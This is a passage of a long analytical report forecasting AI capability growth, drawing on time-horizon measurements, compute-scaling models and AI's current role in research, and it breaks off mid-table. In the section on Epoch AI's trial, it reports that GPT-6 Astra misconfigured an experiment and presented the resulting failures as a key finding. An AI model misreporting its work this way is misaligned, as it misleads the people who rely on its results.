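A logistic curve estimates the 50% horizon well only if the model fails a fair number of tasks longer than that horizon. The strongest models now solve most of METR's tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only 5 of the 228 tasks as taking people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

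Estimates of recent models' time horizons are very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She adds that the human completion times for the longest tasks are also more likely to be guessed. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, Metavert gives a range from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how the attempts are scored. Depending on where its horizon falls in that range, the model could be several doublings ahead of the trend or behind it.

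METR (2026) found in March that using other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and doubled some 80% horizons. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%. Errors in the human times also tend to bias the 50% horizons of the most capable models upward.

METR acknowledged the problem in its November 2026 update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present new evaluations relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warn in the rest of the title that measurement is becoming more difficult. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The human times for the longest tasks are estimates, which is hard to avoid because timing several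 experts on a month-long task would take months of skilled work for a single data point.

Open-ended tasks are also harder to score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Newsroom America describes models as weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. A time horizon of a working week on checkable software tasks therefore doesn't apply to deciding what to study.

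### Benchmark horizons and everyday work

METR thinks horizons also vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. In follow-up studies, it found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves were very different. It also found that models performed much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a stronger version of this criticism with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam used ECI scores to estimate that the best models in September 2026 would have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. That is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one at Google (about 9 minutes). Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart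 predicted.

The size of the gap partly reflects the choice of 80% as the threshold. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. The 80% horizon of 12 minutes is a tenth of that, so success falls slowly as internal tasks get longer. Some requests probably fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing information or an idea that doesn't work. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. METR avoids most such cases by choosing well-specified, feasible tasks.

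Even so, a two-hour horizon in ordinary use is far below a working week. The comparison is a good reason not to treat METR's figures as the length of research projects that models can take over. It is weaker evidence about the rate of growth, because it covers only a few months and relies on an ECI conversion in the range where METR's own measurements are least reliable.

### What ten years of doubling would mean

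If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles 17 times in ten years and grows by a factor of about 145,000. If it doubles every four months, it doubles 30 times and grows by a factor of about a billion. Even the doubling times estimated from METR's old and new sets of tasks, 165 and 131 days, lead to projections that differ by a factor of about 50 after a decade.

If the horizon is 40 hours at the end of 2026, seven-month doubling would bring it to 5.8 million hours by the end of 2036, or about 2,900 years of work by one person, and four-month doubling to more than 20 million years. The horizon would exceed the length of a 40-year career in 2033 on the slower trend and in 2030 on the faster one. No person could serve as a baseline for tasks that long.

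People complete larger projects by dividing them up, but METR's definition excludes work that splits easily into independent parts. A task of 2,900 person-years would therefore have to require constant coordination within a large organisation, and its length would depend on how well the organisation was run. Forecasters would have to redefine or replace "time horizon" long before 2036.

The ECI has the same problem, though less visibly. Another 140 points in ten years would be about six times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Nobody has written benchmarks difficult enough to measure such a score, and we can't tell from the formula what a model with that score could do.

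### Why horizon growth might follow compute growth

Extending either trend for ten years also assumes that its causes continue. Whitfill and colleagues worked out what would happen to time horizons if compute grew more slowly. They start from two equations. The first is

Y = F(AC)

where *Y* is the 50% horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the gain from algorithmic progress, so that *AC* is effective compute. *F* can be any smooth function. Let *g* stand for the growth rate of a quantity's logarithm, so that fivefold growth a year is ln 5, or 1.61. Then

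g_Y = ε(g_C + g_A)

Here *ε* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

The second equation comes from economists' models of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

*E* is the compute used for experiments. A positive *λ* means that more experiments produce faster progress, and a positive *β* means that each further percentage gain gets harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that *g_A* is proportional to *A*^(−*β*)*E*^*λ*. If experiments grow quickly and this expression rises, algorithms improve faster, which raises *A* and pulls the expression down again. It settles where the two effects cancel:

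g_A = (λ/β) g_E

At today's growth rates, Whitfill and colleagues find that half of the adjustment takes only months. Substituting the result into the equation for *g_Y* gives

g_Y = ε(g_C + (λ/β) g_E)

If final training runs and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute *R*, then *g_C* and *g_E* both equal *g_R*, and

g_Y = ε(1 + λ/β) g_R

From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant exponential rates. This is possible only if *ε* was roughly constant, which makes *F* a power law. If *ε* stays constant, halving the growth rate of research compute doubles the horizon's doubling time.

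The estimates of compute growth, algorithmic progress and horizon growth are fairly consistent. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *ε* at about 0.454, so ten times the effective compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The horizon then grows 3.4-fold a year and doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months that Kwa and colleagues measured.

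### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues estimated *ε* from their comparison of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. If *F* is a power law, plotting the log of the horizon against the log of compute should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope in both. A shared slope fitted their 30 data points, which span about four orders of magnitude of compute, with an R² of 0.906.

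Meta used one dataset for all sizes of Llama. An adjustment for this replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same prediction error under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. The adjustment raised the R² to 0.949. A curve that flattens as compute increases fit the data better still, with an R² of 0.972.

Most of the time horizons in this test were estimated indirectly. Only Llama's were measured on METR's tasks, in a less careful evaluation than usual, and the rest were inferred from scores on other benchmarks. The test also covers only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

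More importantly, the test concerns only the first equation. Comparing models built with the same methods can't show whether slower growth in compute would slow the search for better methods. This effect accounts for 40% of the predicted slowdown if *λ*/*β* is 0.68, as threefold algorithmic progress with fivefold growth in compute implies, and 50% if it is 0.95, as a separate estimate for OpenAI suggests.

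### Delays under OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which The Information reported in 2025. The projections stay close to the past trend until about 2028, then show slower growth. The forecast extends the 2029 to 2030 growth rate beyond 2030 and assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving at its past rate.

If compute growth slows, models would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend in compute continued. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after the slowdown begins.

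Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. With the flattening curve from the Llama and Qwen test, one-week tasks at 50% reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two. But part of this forecast is already out of date. If the newest models have a horizon of about 40 hours, two more doublings would bring them to a month of work. They would get there in early 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, and in August 2027 if it doubles every four. Both dates are earlier than 2029, which Whitfill and colleagues forecast for no slowdown.

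### The rule applied to the three paths

Suppose total research compute grows at the same rate as the largest training run. If fivefold growth goes with a doubling time of seven months, the doubling time at another growth rate *x* is

7 × ln 5 / ln x

The doubling time is about 12 months if compute grows 2.5-fold a year and 28 months if it grows 1.5-fold. Starting from a four-month doubling time instead, the figures are 7 and 16 months.

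The same reasoning applies to the ECI if capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho and colleagues found. The yearly gain would fall from 14 points to 8 at 2.5-fold growth and to 3.5 at 1.5-fold growth.

| Path to December 2036 | Gain in ECI | Horizon growth, from 7-month doubling | Horizon growth, from 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 140 points | 145,000x | about 1 billion x |
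| Slowing | 92 points | 2,400x | 830,000x |
| Flat-spending | 44 points | 42x | 700x |

On the flat-spending path, a horizon of 40 hours would grow by 2036 to about ten months of work in the seven-month case and to 14 years in the four-month case. The ECI would rise by almost twice as much as it did from GPT-4 to GPT-5. So this model predicts considerable progress even if spending stops growing after 2028, though most of it would arrive years later than if the trend continued. In the seven-month case, the horizon would reach a year of work in 2030 on the steady path, 2031 on the slowing path and 2037 on the flat-spending path.

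On the flat-spending path, the two columns for the horizon differ by a factor of 17, which is about how much something grows in a decade if it doubles every 29 months. The starting rate therefore matters roughly as much as what happens to compute.

### Where the rule could fail

The paths describe a single training run, while the rule depends on all the compute a developer uses for research, and the two can diverge for years. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in mid-2026, yet the best ECI score rose from 147.5 before its release in July 2025 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If progress depended on the size of the largest run, scores should have nearly stopped rising, unless Anthropic trained a much larger model without disclosing it. Total compute kept growing rapidly over the same period, which fits the rule better.

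A developer could therefore stop enlarging its final runs and still make fast progress by running more experiments, so the size of the largest run is a poor early warning of a slowdown. On the flat-spending path, this fast progress would not last, because total research compute eventually meets the same limits on chips and money.

The recent acceleration fits the rule less well, because horizons began to grow faster in 2024 without a matching increase in the growth of training compute, so the ratio between the two rates changed. Developers may have been able to expand reinforcement learning very quickly because it started from a small base. If so, horizon growth should fall back towards the older rate once this stage uses a large share of training compute, as Ord's analysis suggests, and the seven-month column is the better guide. If reasoning models instead permanently gain more from each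 increase in compute, the four-month column is closer. There are too few data since 2024, and the measurements of the newest models are too uncertain, to decide between these explanations.

Whitfill and colleagues also omit researchers from their equation for algorithmic progress, and acknowledge that this rules out by assumption a rapid loop in which AI improves itself through better software alone. An appendix adds human labour, with weights of about two thirds for labour and one third for experimental compute. OpenAI's staff has grown 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, halving compute growth would slow horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

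The result changes much more if AI can supply the labour. On the same figures, with compute growing 1.5-fold a year and staff 1.6-fold, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about 20 months. If AI made the effective research workforce grow tenfold a year, the doubling time would be only about 8 months. That tenfold rate is hypothetical, and the formula assumes that researchers can make up for scarce compute quite easily. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR has found that progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its earlier rate (interval 1.3 to 3) and attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing research. A model without AI labour may therefore already omit a large influence on the trend.

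## What language models do in research now

Language models produce their best research results where a computer can check the answer, weaker results where checking takes a laboratory experiment, and the weakest where it takes a person's judgment. The ECI and the time horizon mostly cover work that a computer can check, so they show little of this difference.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Anthropic's Claude translated the existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, with limited human guidance.

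On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude had helped to find. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians use these points to estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. They valued a proof mainly for the new ideas it would require.

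Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how the work was divided. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and found the right counterpart to that setting in the real problem. After that, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge mentions tens of surprising contributions from Claude and describes one. An older argument for a related problem uses a technique that has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, and Claude suggested imitating it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. The length of the chain grows with the square root of the range of numbers considered. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November, when a more general version of the hypothesis was proved.

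The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The next day, volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

- Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
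- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, which also passed.

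Mathematicians therefore know the proof is correct but do not yet understand it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge published no conventional paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which still depends on 13 statements that the guide does not prove. Williams thinks the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere in mathematics.

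OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 involved much less human guidance. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. Torres, summarising Quanta Magazine's coverage, counts 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Mowshowitz's October post *New Math from OpenAI* says OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, which makes about one result for every 11 problems. People still had to pose and collect the problems.

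About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, a blog on formal mathematics. The rest need human referees. Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, which is a small share, but that count reflects only the errors found within a day.

How much of the work people did is sometimes disputed. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Awan (2026) asks in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* how much of the credit belongs to earlier human research. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger solution of their own.

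### Research software and machine learning

A computer can run a program and its tests, but passing those tests doesn't show that an experiment was worth running. The research tasks that OpenAI's agents now complete almost half the time came from people who had already decided what they wanted.

In a study summarised in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), AI carried out research more independently. It avoided the loops of engineering errors that nine of the eleven people who recorded their expectations had predicted. Its weakness was in the science. One reviewer, David Africa, found the experiments and methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". Some coauthors blame a lack of creativity, while others blame poor reasoning or a tendency to hold on to an early belief. The cause matters for a forecast because developers already know how to train models to reason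 better, at least on checkable problems.

An earlier experiment shows that research ideas are hard to judge before anyone tries them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, from 2025, Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas about language processing from either human experts or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Reviewers had previously rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts'. After seeing the finished projects, reviewers gave both groups of ideas lower ratings, but the drop was significantly larger for the model's ideas. The ideas came from a 2024 model, so the size of the gap is out of date. Carrying out ideas is still a better test of research ability than asking reviewers to rate proposals.

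### Biology and other laboratory sciences

In biology, a model's hypothesis has little value until someone tests it, and the best-known successes involve hypotheses that a laboratory can test fairly quickly. In *The Virtual Lab*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Swanson and colleagues had a team of AI agents design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. A human researcher gave the agents high-level feedback. The researchers made and tested 92 designs, and two bound better to a recent variant while still binding strongly to the original virus.

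In 2025, Ghareeb and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse described Robin, a system that covered more of the research cycle. Robin searched the literature on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed that drugs might help by making cells in the retina better at clearing debris. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data, suggested a follow-up experiment and proposed further drugs. One of these, the existing glaucoma treatment ripasudil, made cells in the laboratory better at clearing debris.

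Google's AI co-scientist, also from 2025, proposed existing drugs that slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. In another test, it proposed an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had already confirmed this explanation but had not yet published it. The test was useful because the answer was known, but the researchers had chosen the question, which is often the harder part.

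These studies show that models can propose hypotheses worth testing. They are much weaker evidence that models choose better than specialists, because none tested an equal number of candidates that experts picked without AI. They also leave out most of the steps in developing a treatment, and a drug that works on cells often fails in patients.

Automated laboratories let a model test many more ideas. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making proteins without living cells. Robots ran the reactions, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds, the cost of making one test protein was 40% below the previous best. People still supervised the system and handled the materials. The task had a single number to improve and gave quick results, which makes it more like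 reinforcement learning on checkable problems than like most biology.

### Whole pieces of work

Research also includes a lot of ordinary office work, and Epoch AI has tested whether models could take over some of the work its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 trial in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee gets. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

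Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. It stresses that a task that scores 65% has still failed, because someone has to find and fix the remaining problems. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements.

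The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An error like this is more dangerous to research than a crash because the report looks complete.

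Epoch AI repeated the trial in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two with the best available scores on the ECI, a measure of general capability.

The trial is a limited measure of progress. It covers a handful of tasks at one organisation, and Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart most of the time, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. An average over the remaining tasks will therefore understate how much has changed. The trial also bans human help, so it excludes the way most people use these models, asking for a draft and then correcting it.

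Success rates are even lower on other tests of whole projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* covers AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from projects that last several weeks, with thousands of scattered messages, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 did best, but met every criterion on just 3% of the tasks. The Remote Labor Index uses paid projects from freelance platforms. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in late 2025, and that the figure was still below 5% in mid-2026.

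Those percentages are low partly because a single flaw fails a task. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. It would meet all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 99% per requirement, it would succeed 82% of the time. Low scores could therefore rise quickly if models keep getting more reliable at meeting individual requirements.

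Even high scores on such benchmarks would not show that a model could do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks and found their tasks too well defined and self-contained to show this. A large part of research is finding out what the task should be.

### Learning on the job

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, showed no improvement over 30 games of Earthborne Rangers. A new member of a research group, by contrast, is usually slow at first and improves with practice. Epoch AI chose this card-based game because it is too obscure for models to have memorised. The models had the rulebook and a card database, and could keep notes between games. They were told that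 only the last fifth of their games would count, so they could use the others to experiment. All three stayed far below an expert player, who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives.

The models kept repeating the same mistakes. In this game, "fatigue" removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and can play 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 per round and played fewer than eight rounds a day, while random play lasts about five. The models also tried few different decks, although the strongest may be able to score twice as much as the weakest. Advice from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the models had trouble applying lessons as well as finding them. A more explicit guide later helped more.

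Newer models learn from practice, as Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* shows. Epoch AI compares the better of a model's scores in two games played after eight practice games with the better of its scores in two games played without practice. In July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. But the improvement seems to stop early, because almost doubling the number of games had little further effect.

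Epoch AI also had to change the game's rules. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing Ou's work on the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra discovered how to use one card to avoid much of the game's difficulty and got a perfect score on more than half its attempts. The best human participant had used the same trick. Epoch AI considered it legitimate but banned the card because it wanted to measure broader learning. In research, a similar shortcut could be a clever method or a way to satisfy a measure without answering the question, and someone has to check which it is.

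An outside audit by Generality Labs in July concluded that the setup probably understated what models could learn. Agents left contradictions in their notes uncorrected and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors suggested forcing the agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined, arguing that keeping good notes is part of the ability it wants to measure.

Results on another test of unfamiliar tasks, ARC-AGI-3, also depend on how a model keeps track of earlier work. The test consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than people to carry out a solution. Willison notes that Astra scored 62.7% with the default software and 99.9% with OpenAI software that preserves its reasoning between steps.

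Both tests give clear feedback within minutes or hours. One session of Earthborne Rangers takes an experienced person two to four hours. But a scientist may wait months to find out whether an approach worked, and the answer is often ambiguous. A gain from eight practice games shows that a model can learn on the job, but it is only weak evidence that a model could get steadily better at running a research programme.

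### People working with AI

Controlled studies measure how much AI helps people with their work, whether or not it could do that work alone. In a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues, 95 programmers wrote a small web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, finished 56% faster. Cui and colleagues later combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Access to Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced developers.

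METR found the opposite in 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and had them do 246 tasks on their own projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. They knew their code well and had high standards for it, which left less for an assistant to add. Their misjudgment is also a strong reason to distrust surveys in which researchers estimate their own time savings.

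METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, and that interval also included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably underestimated the time saved, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Such trials are getting harder to run because the people who benefit most from AI are reluctant to work without it.

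*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial from 2026, found little or no benefit from language models in laboratory work. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked on biology tasks for up to eight weeks, with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Good written advice apparently made up for only a little of the participants' lack of practical skill.

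All these trials used models from 2025 or earlier, before agents could complete software tasks that take a person a working week, so they probably understate what programmers gain today. The laboratory result is likely to change more slowly, because a better model does not improve anyone's manual skill.

The table sorts the current results by how much people contributed.

| Field | Done alone | Done with a person | Not yet done reliably |
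|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solving some open problems from a single prompt | Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Explaining the longest proofs so that mathematicians can use their ideas |
| Research software and machine learning | Well-specified coding and data analysis | Projects in which a person sets the question and checks the result | Choosing informative experiments and interpreting them correctly |
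| Biology and other laboratory sciences | Designing batches of reactions for a supervised automated laboratory | Proposing drugs and proteins that people then test | Manual laboratory work, and predicting what will help patients |
| Reports, graphics and research planning | Basic charts | Drafts and research ideas that staff correct | Whole tasks to an employee's standard |

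## From automated tasks to faster research

A field advances only when someone completes every step between a question and a result that other people can use. Language models now do some of these steps far faster than people but can barely do others, so progress increasingly depends on the slower steps.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

Let *f* be the share of research time spent on tasks that AI takes over, and *s* the factor by which AI speeds them up. A project that used to take one year now takes 1 − *f* years for the unchanged tasks and *f*/*s* years for the automated ones. The overall speed-up is

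S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and apply it to programs that can only partly be split across many processors. If AI does 80% of the work 100 times faster, the overall speed-up, *S*, is 1/(0.2 + 0.008), or 4.8. If it does 95% of the work at that speed, *S* is 16.8. In the 80% case, the unchanged tasks take up 96% of the remaining time. Making the AI infinitely fast would therefore raise *S* only from 4.8 to 5, while automating half of the unchanged work at the original 100-fold speed would raise it to 9.2.

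The formula treats research as a fixed list of tasks in fixed proportions. In practice, a chemist with cheap simulations can run thousands of them to decide which ten molecules to make, and so needs fewer experiments for each discovery. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If *σ* is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, researchers do about 5% more of it relative to the other. If *σ* is zero, they always need the tasks in the same proportions.

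The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between tasks so as to make progress as fast as possible. Written in terms of *σ*, the speed-up in that model is

S = [(1 − f) + f × s^(−(1−σ))]^(−1/(1−σ))

where *f* is now the share of spending that goes to the tasks AI speeds up. With *σ* at zero, this is the simple formula again. As long as *σ* is below one, there is a limit to what faster AI can achieve, because some of every task is essential.

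Much of the gain from automation comes from moving people and money to the slow steps. A laboratory that doesn't do this ends up with far more analysis but no more experiments. The table compares the two cases when AI does its tasks 100 times faster.

| Elasticity *σ* | 80% automated, people and money stay | 80% automated, people and money move | 95% automated, people and money stay | 95% automated, people and money move |
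|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0x | 4.8x | 1.0x | 16.8x |
| 0.25 | 1.7x | 7.3x | 2.7x | 29x |
| 0.5 | 4.8x | 12.8x | 16.8x | 47.6x |

The simple formula therefore assumes that researchers spend the time they save on the remaining tasks. A data analyst can't quickly become a skilled laboratory technician, so a field might start near the "stay" columns and take years to reach the others. Benjamin Jones also holds wages and prices constant, which is reasonable for one laboratory. But if every laboratory tried to hire the same technicians, their wages would rise and each budget would buy fewer experiments.

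In Jones's examples, *σ* is 0.5 and a third of research spending goes to machines, materials and buildings. If AI took over 25% of what human researchers do and machines became infinitely good at all their tasks, progress would be four times as fast. If AI took over 90%, it would be 225 times as fast. With *σ* at zero, progress would be only 2 and 15 times as fast. All four limits are generous, because they assume that telescopes and centrifuges improve without limit along with AI.

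Few measurements of *σ* exist. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour, and a study of software development, described below, gives 0.25. Neither figure comes from laboratory science.

All these speed-ups are initial effects of better AI on a field. Benjamin Jones notes that in economic growth and chip-making, each further percentage gain has become harder to achieve as knowledge has advanced. If that continues, a burst of faster progress will use up the easier discoveries sooner, and the long-run gain will be smaller than the initial one.

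### Experiments, equipment and data

Some steps stay slow because each has to wait for the result of the one before. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to lower a robot factory's production costs. However many engineers join the project, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to build it first.

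Clinical trials have the same problem. More money pays for more trials at once, but it does not make patients' diseases progress faster. Suppose a new drug needs seven years of testing in people. Even if AI multiplied the number of candidates tenfold, a drug that entered testing in 2030 would not finish by the end of 2036. In medicine, it is therefore much harder to justify a forecast that each discovery will take a tenth of the time than a forecast of ten times as many discoveries. Regulators could shorten the process, and Epoch AI expects strong pressure on them to do so if promising candidates pile up.

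Models also need data that may not exist yet. Epoch AI considers specialist data a likely bottleneck for predicting how molecules behave, because laboratories have to run experiments to collect it. Mathematics needs no experiments, but many areas of it are covered by a small number of papers. Those papers usually present the finished proof and leave out the failed attempts that a model could learn from.

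| Field | Work that AI can speed up most | Steps likely to stay slow |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Writing and testing code | Deciding what to build, reviewing it and finding users |
| Mathematics | Searching for proofs and checking them formally | Choosing problems and understanding long proofs |
| Molecular biology | Reading papers, predicting structures and analysing data | Collecting specialist data, running experiments and testing in patients |
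| Weather prediction | Running forecasts | Installing sensors and collecting data on rare extreme events |
| Particle physics | Analysing data | Building and running accelerators |

Epoch AI adds that a mathematical result can take years to reach applied research, so faster progress in mathematics may have little visible effect elsewhere at first.

### Checking the results

When AI produces more results, someone or something has to check them. Unlike researchers in most other fields, mathematicians can leave much of this checking to a tool, the proof checker Lean. For example, MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a Lean certificate for each of a set of AI-generated proofs.

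*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other developers review before accepting. It paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

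Developers made about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they gained experience, with output per developer nearly doubling by the tenth month. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the pull requests became larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into more of them. Most of the gain was in newer projects, with very little in old ones. After strictly controlling for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues attribute a 1.5-fold increase to AI. They can't establish the exact size of the effect because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

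By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. If the whole doubling came from AI, the simple formula implies that AI removed only about half of the work per pull request. Review was part of the remaining work. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review came to cover more of them than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers did not have to undo or fix changes more often than before. That is reassuring, though some kinds of damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to extend, could take longer than ten months to appear.

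Reviewers outside companies also seem to let AI-assisted work through quickly. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people make with AI in open-source projects close without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got approval faster than core members of the project. Less checking removes a bottleneck from the formula, but it may also lower the value of each result.

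### From more code to more software

A pull request is only a step towards software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra activity reaches users. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. After developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, their output grew as follows:

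| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
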